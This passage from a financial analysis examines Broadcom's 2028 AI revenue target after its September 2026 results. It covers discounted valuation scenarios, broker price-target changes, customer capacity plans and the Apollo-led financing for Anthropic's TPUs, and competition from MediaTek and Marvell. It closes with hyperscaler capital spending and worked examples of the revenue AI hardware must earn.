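The figures might still be compatible. Tan said that some customers order complete racks while others order only chips, so Broadcom may earn much more from one gigawatt than from another. The $20 billion to $30 billion may describe only the larger orders. Tan may also expect long construction delays and have allowed for them in his targets. If customers deployed all 30 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2028, and Broadcom earned even $20 billion from each, its AI revenue for the two years would be $600 billion. Investors can't tell from the call how much of the difference comes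 from caution and how much from customers planning more than they can build.

Tan expects revenue per gigawatt to stay about the same as chips improve. Each new generation of chip costs more but also uses more power, so a gigawatt can run fewer of them. If a new chip costs 50% more and draws 50% more power, a gigawatt powers a third fewer chips, for the same total price. If Tan is right, Broadcom can't rely on rising chip prices to double its AI revenue. Customers will have to build and power about twice as much capacity, so the 2028 target depends even more on land, power and buildings.

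### What a 2028 target is worth in 2026

At the September 2 close of $367.77, Broadcom's shares traded at 12.3 times the 2028 target of $30 in earnings per share, and at 28 times annualized third-quarter earnings. The first multiple is much lower because earnings would have to more than double to reach the target.

An investor can't simply treat the 2028 earnings as if Broadcom had already made them. The money is more than two years away, and it may never arrive. Investors allow for this by discounting, which means reducing a future value by the yearly return they want for waiting and taking the risk. The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast of the share price:

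- Suppose Broadcom earns $30 a share in fiscal 2028 and the shares then trade at 20 times earnings. That is less than in September 2026, as growth will probably be slower by then.
- The shares would be worth $600 at the end of October 2028, 26 months after the report.
- An investor who wants 10% a year would divide $600 by 1.23, which gives $488 in September 2026.

The table repeats the calculation for other earnings and multiples, always with a 10% discount rate. It leaves out dividends, which would add only about $5 a share.

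| 2028 adjusted earnings per share | Value in September 2026 at 15 times earnings | At 20 times | At 25 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30.00 (target met) | $366 | $488 | $610 |
| $26.50 (analysts' average before the call) | $323 | $431 | $539 |
| $15.00 (target half met) | $183 | $244 | $305 |

If Broadcom achieves only half of the earnings target, the shares are worth half as much at any given multiple. At 20 times earnings, they would be worth $244, a third less than their actual price. The loss could be larger, because investors would probably pay a lower multiple for a company that had missed its target by so much. Earnings would only have to stop growing for Broadcom to end up at half the target, or $15 a share, because its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 already implied about $3.80 a share, or $15.20 a year.

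Missing the AI revenue target by half would do less damage, because Broadcom would still have its software and older chips. With AI revenue of $115 billion in 2028 and an operating margin of 66%, it would earn about $18 a share. At 20 times earnings, the shares would be worth about $300 in September 2026.

The discount rate affects the valuation less than whether Broadcom meets its target. An investor who wants 15% a year instead of 10% would value the shares at $443 if Broadcom met its target and $222 if it got halfway, again at 20 times earnings.

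The actual price, $367.77, was almost exactly halfway between $488 and $244. An investor using these assumptions would have been willing to pay that much if full success and half success were the only possible outcomes and seemed equally likely. Nobody knows whether investors thought this way, and with a multiple of 15 the same price would make sense only if they were nearly certain that Broadcom would meet its target. But the calculation shows that the price left room for considerable doubt. By December 4, the shares had closed at $317.18, less than 11 times the target.

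The table also gives an idea of how much the new earnings target could have moved the price. If the call had raised every investor's earnings forecast from $26.50 to $30 a share, the shares should have gained 13%, other things being equal. They recovered by about 9% from their evening low to their high, and closed lower the next day. Investors probably didn't accept the target in full, and some may have expected more than $26.50 to begin with.

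The shares look slightly less cheap after accounting for share-based pay, which the $30 figure leaves out. This pay is running at about $8 billion a year, or $1.60 a share before tax, and will probably be higher by 2028 if Broadcom hires more engineers or its share price rises.

### How brokers changed their price targets

A price target is a broker's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in 12 months. The table shows the targets of 13 brokers on September 3 and 4. Most come from a list by Benzinga (2026). Rosenblatt's comes from *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Given New $600.00 Price Target at Rosenblatt Securities* (Edgeman, 2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the other three in *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft Broadcom auf 'Outperform'* (2026), *JPMORGAN stuft Broadcom auf 'Overweight'* (2026) and *JEFFERIES stuft Broadcom auf 'Buy'* (2026).

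| Broker | Old target | New target | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosenblatt | $500 | $600 | +$100 |
| Bernstein | $550 | $575 | +$25 |
| Raymond James | $450 | $475 | +$25 |
| Citi | $500 | $515 | +$15 |
| Morgan Stanley | $502 | $505 | +$3 |
| JPMorgan | $580 | $580 | 0 |
| Jefferies | $550 | $550 | 0 |
| StoneX | $545 | $545 | 0 |
| RBC | $400 | $400 | 0 |
| Evercore ISI | $582 | $578 | −$4 |
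| TD Cowen | $500 | $475 | −$25 |
| Truist | $550 | $520 | −$30 |
| D.A. Davidson | $400 | $350 | −$50 |

Five brokers raised their targets, four left them unchanged and four cut them. The average target rose by less than 1%, from $508 to $513, and would have fallen slightly without Rosenblatt's increase. MarketBeat's wider average rose by 2%, from $491.97 in iTiger's report on September 3 to $501.77 on September 9, according to Hupp (2026) in *Broadcom Inc. (NASDAQ:AVGO) Receives $501.77 Consensus Target Price from Analysts*. The second figure covered one more firm, so the increase may not be entirely due to brokers revising their targets.

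These changes are small given that the 2028 earnings target was 13% above the average estimate. Some analysts had probably already assumed strong growth in 2028, as KeyBanc had. Others may have raised their earnings forecasts but applied a lower multiple to them. Assuming 20 times earnings and a 10% return, as above, a price of $502 in September 2027 corresponds to 2028 earnings of about $28 a share, which is between the old average estimate and Tan's target.

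Analysts' price targets were still far above the market price. MarketBeat's average of $501.77 was 40% higher than the September 3 close of about $358, and only D.A. Davidson's target was below that close. The gap had grown by late September, when Google listed 30 targets averaging $519.21 and the shares were at $351.19. Google and MarketBeat don't count the same analysts, but neither average fell with the share price.

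### The case for and against the outlook

The favorable analysts based their views mainly on the later years. Jefferies called the higher AI revenue target the highlight of the report. OTP Bank kept Broadcom on its list of top shares, although it expected the quarterly figures to hurt the price at first. It thought long-term customer agreements had made future revenue easier to predict. It also calculated that the shares were about 20% cheaper than competitors' shares relative to measures such as earnings, and considered $480 a fair price. That is close to the $488 in the illustration, which assumes Broadcom meets its target in full.

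Patrick Moorhead thought the deployments planned through 2028 closed most of the gap to what the market wanted. In the Reuters report in The Standard, he also called them "committed capacity, not aspiration". If the capacity is committed, investors should discount the 2028 target much less heavily.

Tan was more careful. He said that Broadcom had "line of sight" to the 2028 deployments, but he told Rasgon that he did not count on all 30 gigawatts reaching production in time. A customer may intend to install 10 gigawatts and still lack the buildings or the money. Moorhead's view is better supported on Broadcom's side of the arrangement, since the company says it has secured the supply.

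OTP Bank's list of risks covers much of the case for caution. The bank noted that most AI chip revenue comes from six customers, and warned that gross margins could keep falling, Marvell could take some of Broadcom's business, and AI companies could find it harder to finance their data centers. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen, one of the brokers that cut their price targets, had asked on the call how Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for the capacity they planned for 2028.

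## The customers behind the outlook, their financing and rival chip designers

Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 21 of the roughly 30 gigawatts that Broadcom's customers want for 2027 and 2028. Both need far more equipment than their cash flow can cover, so Broadcom has helped arrange loans from outside investors and guaranteed most of the first one. Google can pay for its own chips, but it is also giving work to other chip designers. On November 20, a report that Google had cut its plans for one Broadcom chip sent the shares down about four times as far, in percentage terms, as the September results had.

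### Planned capacity and signed contracts

On the September call, Tan described the plans of four of Broadcom's six accelerator customers. The table compares those plans, taken from StatementDog's transcript, with what the customers had ordered or signed for. Most of the order details come from MarketBeat's transcript of the June call.

| Customer | Plans Tan described in September | Orders and agreements |
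| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 gigawatt in 2026, 5 in 2027, a further 10 in 2028 | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, on top of the first |
| OpenAI | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, over 5 in 2028 | 1.3 gigawatts |
| Meta | 3 gigawatts through 2028 | 1 gigawatt |
| Google | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year | Long-term supply agreement |
| Two others | No figure | $6 billion of orders |

Anthropic (2026) announced on April 6 that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom said in a filing, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of this capacity through Broadcom. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts depends on its continued commercial performance. Five months later, Tan expected Anthropic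 to install 5 gigawatts in 2027 alone and to become Broadcom's largest accelerator customer that year.

OpenAI's plan for 2028 depends partly on the successor to the Jalapeno chip, which in September was still approaching tape-out, the stage at which a finished design goes to the factory. Meta's 3 gigawatts cover three generations of its MTIA accelerator, all of which Broadcom expects to deliver by the end of 2027.

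Contracts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta total 5.8 gigawatts, about a quarter of the roughly 24 gigawatts that Tan described for them from 2027 on. The three customers may have signed more since June, and Anthropic's October filing suggests that Anthropic has. But on September 2 there was little public evidence for Moorhead's view that the deployments through 2028 were committed capacity.

Broadcom's commitments to its own suppliers are firmer. Its quarterly report for the period to May 3 listed $128 billion of unconditional purchase commitments, nearly all for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Tan's revenue targets for those two years total $345 billion. If chips cost Broadcom 33 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need about $114 billion of supplies to meet those targets. The commitments therefore support Tan's statement that he had secured enough supply. But if customers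 cut back, Broadcom would have to pay for parts it might not need.

The same report estimated that the five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of revenue, up from 40% a year earlier. That share will probably rise, since nearly all the growth Broadcom expects is in AI chips for a few companies.

### How the Apollo and Blackstone financing works

An AI developer has to pay for chips before the chips generate revenue. In June 2026, Broadcom set up a financing program called the AI XPV platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Thuener said on the September call that the program should enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Tan said the other four accelerator customers could pay for their chips themselves.

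The first deal raised about $35 billion for Anthropic. Funds managed by Apollo led it, and Blackstone and several large banks took part, according to *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) by Latham & Watkins, which advised Apollo. The law firm described the money as committed capital that the investors provide in stages over several years. The financing pays for a little over 1 gigawatt.

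The deal works as follows:

1. An Apollo unit called Atlas SP Partners set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold these chips and the debts attached to them.
2. The vehicle raises money from investors, mostly by selling them notes, which are loans that investors can trade.
3. It uses the money to buy racks of TPUs, and it owns them.
4. Anthropic rents the racks on five-year leases.
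5. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest on the notes and repay them.

The vehicle therefore borrows the money, not Anthropic or Broadcom. Broadcom benefits because it can sell the chips before Anthropic earns the money to buy them.

The vehicle sold three kinds of notes. The amounts for the A1 and A2 notes come from the finance site Inforcapital, and the remaining terms come from the business news site Quartz (2026).

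| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Investors in the B notes earn 2.75 percentage points more than those in the A2 notes. Part of the difference compensates them for the lack of a guarantee, and the rest for ranking behind the senior A notes, whose holders have the first claim on the vehicle's money. Without Broadcom's guarantee, Anthropic's rent would have to cover higher interest.

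The research group Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt for this round of Anthropic's expansion. Roughly $35 billion of it pays for the TPUs, and the rest is for five Fluidstack data centers, which are financed separately.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic stops paying rent, the vehicle can sell the chips. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom must pay whatever the vehicle still owes on the A1 and A2 notes, as Quartz reported. An invented example:

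Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle owes $20 billion on the A notes and $4.5 billion on the B notes. The racks sell for $8 billion, which all goes to the A noteholders, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $12 billion. The B noteholders and the vehicle's owners get nothing.

If the racks sold for $22 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing, and the holders of the B notes would get back $2 billion. Broadcom could also avoid a sale by taking over the lease, and it might find another customer for the racks.

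Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure rises as Anthropic receives the racks and falls as it pays rent, which may be why the maximum is a little below the $30 billion of guaranteed notes. A complete loss would cost about $5.90 a share, or 1.6% of the September 2 share price. Broadcom could absorb that loss, although it had only $24 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter.

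Thuener called such guarantees "modest" and low risk, citing the AI labs' rising profitability and the lasting value of the chips. The risk may be low, but a guarantee on 87% of the notes is not modest. The labs' profits and the chips' value could also fall together. Anthropic would be most likely to default after a sharp drop in demand for AI, when used TPUs would be hard to sell. Broadcom's new orders would probably be falling too, so it would have to pay out while its own profits were shrinking.

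Jack Adair of Melius Research asked on the call whether investors should expect about $29 billion of exposure for each additional gigawatt. Thuener said that each deal would have its own terms and that Broadcom had nothing to announce. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would mean $580 billion of guarantees, about a third of Broadcom's market value in September. The real total would be lower, because Anthropic would be paying off the early leases while later ones began, and other investors may accept weaker guarantees. Shareholders still don't know how much exposure further deals would add, which matters more to them than the first $29 billion.

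Tan defended the financing as a good investment. He compared Anthropic and OpenAI to two geniuses in outer Mongolia who need help getting to college, and said each gigawatt could bring them $30 billion of revenue a year. The chips for a gigawatt cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year over five years before interest. The rent looks easy to pay with that much revenue, though the labs also pay for buildings, electricity and research.

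### Anthropic's obligations for chips

Anthropic filed to go public in late October, which gave investors their first detailed look at what it owes. Its contracts for TPUs and GPUs come to roughly $800 billion, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An amended filing on November 10 put all purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of them for computing, and some run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gave the timing:

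- $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.
- Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.
- That leaves about $449 billion for later years.

Fortune reported a third figure, saying that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026). The three totals probably cover different contracts and periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

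Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, Downing reported, or about $18 billion a year. The first year's payments of $70.7 billion are about four times that, though they may include some items that the bill did not.

These totals make Tan's plans for Anthropic more believable because they show that Anthropic has committed to buying computing capacity on this scale, but they don't show how much of it will come from Broadcom. At the first deal's price, the 15 gigawatts Tan expects in 2027 and 2028 would cost about $525 billion, well over half of Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers, including those that provide GPUs. Either Broadcom's chips make up most of those commitments, or Anthropic has not yet signed for all 15 gigawatts.

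The value of a signed contract also depends on the customer's ability to pay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic must honor its commitments while its own customers can leave at any time. If their demand slowed, the fixed payments would squeeze Anthropic's margins. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

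The exhibits to the filing also revealed a closer financial tie to Broadcom. They describe $42 billion of notes at 9% interest that pay Anthropic's rent for chips. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash. Instead, it is added to the debt and compounds. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

Rijo calls these Broadcom's notes, which probably means Broadcom is the lender. If so, it would be lending a customer the money to rent Broadcom's chips. Thuener had described a different approach in September, saying outside partners would put up the money "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". The return would be attractive if Anthropic pays, since Broadcom's fixed-rate debt costs it 4% on average. But Broadcom would collect no cash from the loan for years, and any loss would come on top of the $29 billion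 guarantee.

Investors learned of these notes nearly two months after the September report, so the notes can't explain the share price that week. They do partly answer Buchalter's question on the September call about how Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for their 2028 capacity, since it seems Broadcom will help finance Anthropic's.

The two labs often run their models in data centers owned by cloud companies, which may prefer other chips, so Arya of Bank of America asked how Tan could be certain that Broadcom would get the business. Tan replied that the labs wanted their own chips and would run their own data centers as soon as they could. Forlini reported that Anthropic's filing includes plans for the company's own data centers, which supports Tan's second claim.

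### Google's agreements with Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek

Google doesn't need help with financing, but it has more ways to reduce its dependence on Broadcom. It owns the TPU's architecture and software, so it can ask another company to turn the next version into a working chip.

Besides the long-term agreement on future TPU generations, Broadcom signed a second one with Google in April. It agreed to supply parts for Google's AI racks, including networking equipment, until 2031, Tom's Hardware reported. Rooprai reported that the supply of custom chips also runs through 2031. The agreements make it unlikely that Google will drop Broadcom soon, but they don't prevent Google from shifting some orders to another chip designer.

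MediaTek designs Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, and Broadcom designs the TPU 8i, so Google can already shift spending from Broadcom to MediaTek by doing more training, even if it has no complaint about Broadcom's work. Tan said on the September call that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, even though work on the 8t had started earlier. Tan is a better source on who designed which chip than heise online, which had the two reversed.

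Marvell is a longer-term threat to Broadcom. In August, it agreed to a custom chip deal under which Google could take a stake in Marvell worth up to $12.2 billion, Rooprai reported. A large stake would give Google another reason to send Marvell work, because Google would gain from Marvell's success. But Tan said Broadcom and Google were already developing the TPUs that would meet demand in 2028 and 2029. A design that Marvell began in August 2026 is unlikely to take much revenue from Broadcom before then.

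Tan argues that Broadcom delivers faster than anyone else. He said the company had consistently taken TPUs from definition to production without redoing the design, and he called its technology a deep moat. Broadcom was first with the 8i, which supports his claim. But speed matters less if Google mainly wants a lower price or a second supplier, and MediaTek was reportedly cheaper on the previous TPU.

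Arya also asked why Google, which says it is short of supply, wasn't taking more of Broadcom's chips. Tan replied at length about Anthropic and OpenAI and never returned to Google.

### The November 20 report

On November 20, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, reported that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i by about 1 million units, or roughly 20% of that year's shipments. Most of the cut was in an expensive version, the 8i Max, or Whalefish. Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026) carried the news at 10:54 a.m. Eastern time, while US markets were open. Broadcom's shares fell 11% to 12% that day. The lower figure is from Seyfferth's *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (2026).

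Kuo's evidence was an industry survey. Such surveys can pick up changes in orders before companies announce them, but outsiders can't check the answers. Kuo also expected Google to order more of MediaTek's 8t in 2027, though the details were not yet settled. The explanation in TMTPost's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* was that Google had repeatedly given priority for computing power to developing its most advanced models. With chips and electricity both scarce, more capacity for that work would leave less for other uses.

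If Kuo is right about the reason, the cut is not a sign that Google wants less AI computing or is unhappy with Broadcom. It would still hurt Broadcom. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much:

- Accelerators brought in 73% of AI revenue in the third quarter. The same share of Tan's $115 billion target for fiscal 2027 is $84 billion.
- If all of that came from the TPU 8i, a 20% cut would cost Broadcom $17 billion of revenue.
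- At 46 cents of after-tax profit per dollar, it would lose about $7.8 billion, or $1.60 a share.

This figure is probably too high because OpenAI and Meta buy other accelerators, although the concentration on the expensive version would raise it. Some of the cut would also fall in fiscal 2028, which begins in November 2027.

Even at the lower share prices of early December, an 11% fall is about $35 a share, more than 20 times the estimated one-year loss of profit of $1.60 a share. That is too large for a one-year change in Google's plans, so investors must have feared that Google would keep giving Broadcom less work. The shares traded at about 24 times earnings in early December, and at that multiple a permanent loss of $1.60 a year would be worth $38 a share, which is close to the size of the fall. However, $1.60 is a high estimate, and other news may have contributed to the fall.

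Kuo's report leaves open whether another customer will take the chips that Google gave up. Anthropic also plans to use the TPU 8i, and Tan said in September that demand for 2027 exceeded his outlook. If Anthropic or another customer takes the chips, Broadcom may lose little or no revenue, but it would depend more on a customer that needs financing and less on one that can pay for the chips itself. The buyer would also need data centers with enough electricity, which is one of the things Kuo said Google lacked.

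In July, when Broadcom's shares were about 20% below their record high, Morgan Stanley thought similar worries about MediaTek were overdone and that Broadcom remained a core beneficiary of AI spending. TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026), which reported this view, attributed the decline partly to MediaTek's gains in TPU orders and partly to investors moving their money into AI companies whose products were in short supply. Broadcom's large plans for Anthropic and OpenAI support Morgan Stanley's view, because Broadcom can grow even if Google's share of its sales shrinks. But that view came before Google's deal with Marvell and four months before Kuo's report, so it doesn't account for either.

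By December 1, Goldman Sachs had cut its price target from $540 to $460 and UBS had cut its target from $470 to $425, though both kept their Buy ratings, according to EconoTimes. On December 9, analysts can ask Tan about Google's plans for 2027.

### The share price up to early December

Broadcom's shares fell only slightly in the weeks after the September report, from about $358 on September 3 to $351.19 in late September. EconoTimes reported that they closed at $327.08 on November 30, up 2.3% on the day but 7% below the late-September price. The shares lost more than 7% on November 20 alone, so they must have risen at other times in those two months.

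The shares closed at $317.18 on December 4, down about $51 since September 2. Only about $10 of that decline came on the day after the results.

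## Doubts about returns on AI infrastructure spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $210 billion on capital expenditure from July to September 2026, and only Microsoft had cash left over. If AI doesn't earn enough to justify such spending, Broadcom's customers will eventually buy fewer chips. But doubts about the whole AI sector explain little of Broadcom's fall on September 3, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta shares rose that day.

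### How buyers' returns affect Broadcom's shares

Broadcom earns its revenue when it delivers chips, whether or not the buyer ever makes a profit from them. The buyer's profit still matters to Broadcom's shareholders, through several steps:

1. AI developers sell the use of their models, and cloud companies rent out computing capacity.
2. This revenue and the profits from older businesses, such as search advertising, provide cash. Companies that need more can borrow or sell shares.
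3. The companies set their capital expenditure according to their cash, the terms on which they can borrow, and the AI revenue they expect.
4. Part of that spending goes to orders for accelerators and networking chips.
5. Investors estimate Broadcom's future earnings from those orders and decide how much to pay for them.

Broadcom's revenue depends on the chips its customers buy each year. If they bought the same amount every year, their computing capacity could keep growing while Broadcom's AI revenue stayed flat. Tan's plan to double AI revenue in fiscal 2028 requires customers to buy about twice as much as the year before.

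Doubts about later years can lower Broadcom's share price long before any customer cancels an order. On September 2, the shares traded at 27.7 times annualized adjusted earnings. If that multiple fell to 25, the shares would lose about 10% with no change in current earnings. The fall on September 3 lowered the multiple to about 27.

### Capital expenditure, cash flow and debt

The table shows the four companies' spending in the two quarters they reported in July and October. Most of the capital expenditure figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the free cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The companies define these measures slightly differently.

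| $ billions | Capital expenditure, April to June | Capital expenditure, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 55 | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 45.2 | +18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135 to 145 |
| Total | 172 | 210 | −26 | 720 to 740 |

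On September 2, investors knew only the April to June figures. Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative for the first time, at −$5.9 billion, and Meta's had shrunk to $0.8 billion. The larger deficits became public in October, too late to influence the reaction to Broadcom's report.

The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon accounted for much of the decline. Its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion over the 12 months, but its spending on property and equipment pushed its free cash flow to −$42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026).

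Data centers account for only part of the pressure on Alphabet's cash flow. The company also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up stocks of TPU systems to sell to other companies. Microsoft spent less than the $50 billion or more it had planned, but only because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late.

Companies can cover a deficit by borrowing. Alphabet issued $51.8 billion of bonds in the first half of the year, according to 中财网's *AI热潮下科技巨头狂借债近2000亿美元* (2026). In the third quarter it sold another $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The bonds and notes total about $80 billion over nine months. Alphabet had also stopped buying back its shares.

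*AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (中财网, 2026) reports that Amazon had issued about $53 billion of bonds by late July. This figure is less certain because the same article put Alphabet's bonds at only about $20 billion. *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and the software company Oracle had together issued roughly $194 billion by early August, nearly twice their total for all of 2025. The count excluded Microsoft, which had less need to borrow because its free cash flow was still positive.

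The companies have promised to pay more than their bond sales show. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors therefore put up about $33 billion, but Meta will owe the rent. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. The Bank of England put the potential exposure of the largest cloud companies at just over $4 trillion, including debt and commitments outside their balance sheets, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

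Such commitments make a sudden drop in orders for Broadcom's chips less likely. But they leave customers less room to adjust if AI revenue disappoints, and new chip orders may be easier to cut than rent.

Not all of this spending reaches Broadcom. Amazon, the largest spender, has its own accelerator, Trainium. The company intends to offer the chip outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). Some of Amazon's investment could therefore help a competitor to Broadcom's chips.

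### Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue and losses

Anthropic is growing much faster than any of the large cloud companies, but its computing costs are also rising quickly. The table uses figures from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) minus the second-quarter figures.

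| Anthropic in 2026, $ billions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so part of the slowdown came from lower prices rather than weaker use.

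Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on computing capacity it had bought at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put this spending at $5 billion. The loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

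Anthropic's operating result is a much better guide to whether it can pay for chips than its net loss. In 2025 it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months looks far more alarming, but most of that was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's notes, which holders can convert into shares, had become more valuable.

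Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations due in the following 12 months. The company is unlikely to run out of money soon, but it will need much higher revenue or more outside funding for the years after that.

Broadcom's investors have much less evidence about OpenAI's ability to pay than about Anthropic's, although OpenAI plans to install more than 6 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips in 2027 and 2028. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and its share of OpenAI's results lowered Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, OpenAI raised Microsoft's net income by $0.2 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. This doesn't show that OpenAI has become profitable, because the figure can include gains in the value of Microsoft's stake.

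### How much must $100 billion of hardware earn?

A buyer of AI hardware has to recover the purchase price before the hardware becomes obsolete, pay to run it, and earn a return on the money. An invented example:

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of AI hardware and uses it for six years, after which it is worthless. Electricity, building space, maintenance and staff cost $10 billion a year. The company wants a 10% annual return before tax.

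- Recovering $100 billion over six years, with 10% a year on the part not yet recovered, takes equal payments of $23 billion a year. The formula is the same as for a loan: $100 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁶).
- Adding the running cost gives $33 billion of revenue a year.

Six years is a realistic starting point because Alphabet uses it as the useful life of its servers and networking equipment. The running cost and the 10% return are assumptions. The next table varies the useful life and the return but keeps the running cost at $10 billion.

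| Useful life | Yearly revenue needed for a 10% return | Yearly revenue needed for a 15% return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | $33 billion | $36 billion |
| 5 years | $36 billion | $40 billion |
| 4 years | $42 billion | $45 billion |
| 3 years | $50 billion | $54 billion |

Cutting the hardware's useful life from six years to three raises the required revenue by about half. Raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only about a tenth if the hardware lasts six years. Overestimating how long the chips will stay useful can therefore hurt returns more than a moderate rise in borrowing costs.

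The example assumes that the hardware earns the same amount every year. But customers will probably pay less for an old chip once newer ones do the same work more cheaply. The owner would then have to earn more than the average in the first years to offset the lower income later.

A rough comparison suggests that cloud revenue is growing at about the pace needed for a 10% return on new hardware. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google totaled $110 billion in the third quarter, up $39 billion from a year earlier, or about $157 billion annualized. The three companies plan to spend about $590 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. If two-thirds of that goes to servers and networking equipment, close to Alphabet's 65%, they are buying about $390 billion of hardware. To return 10%, that hardware must earn about $130 billion a year if it lasts six years, $163 billion if it lasts four, and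 $197 billion if it lasts three.

On these figures, the growth in cloud revenue would be enough if the hardware lasts a little over four years. The comparison favors the companies by attributing all of that growth to AI and by including Google's sales of TPU systems, which don't bring in recurring revenue as renting out computing capacity does. But much of the hardware bought in 2026 isn't running yet, so the recent growth came largely from earlier, smaller purchases. Some of the new hardware also supports products that earn money outside the cloud business, such as Google Search and Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

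Applying the example to Anthropic shows how much Broadcom's outlook depends on continued growth. The 15 gigawatts that Tan expects Anthropic to install in 2027 and 2028 would cost about $525 billion at the price of the first deal. If the hardware is used for five years, as in Anthropic's first lease, it would have to earn about $191 billion a year to provide a 10% return. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To reach $191 billion by the end of 2028, its revenue would have to grow by about 12% a quarter, compared with 47% in the latest quarter.

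That seems achievable, but it is a minimum, because Anthropic must also pay for research, staff and computing capacity from other suppliers. If a gigawatt can bring an AI developer $30 billion of revenue a year, as Tan estimates, that would leave plenty for these other costs, since the example requires less than $13 billion.

### The sceptical case

The main worry is that companies are spending far ahead of their AI revenue. In *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) reports that Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, cited forecasts that technology companies' capital expenditure would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Otto said investors still wanted to know how Meta's spending would produce returns for shareholders.

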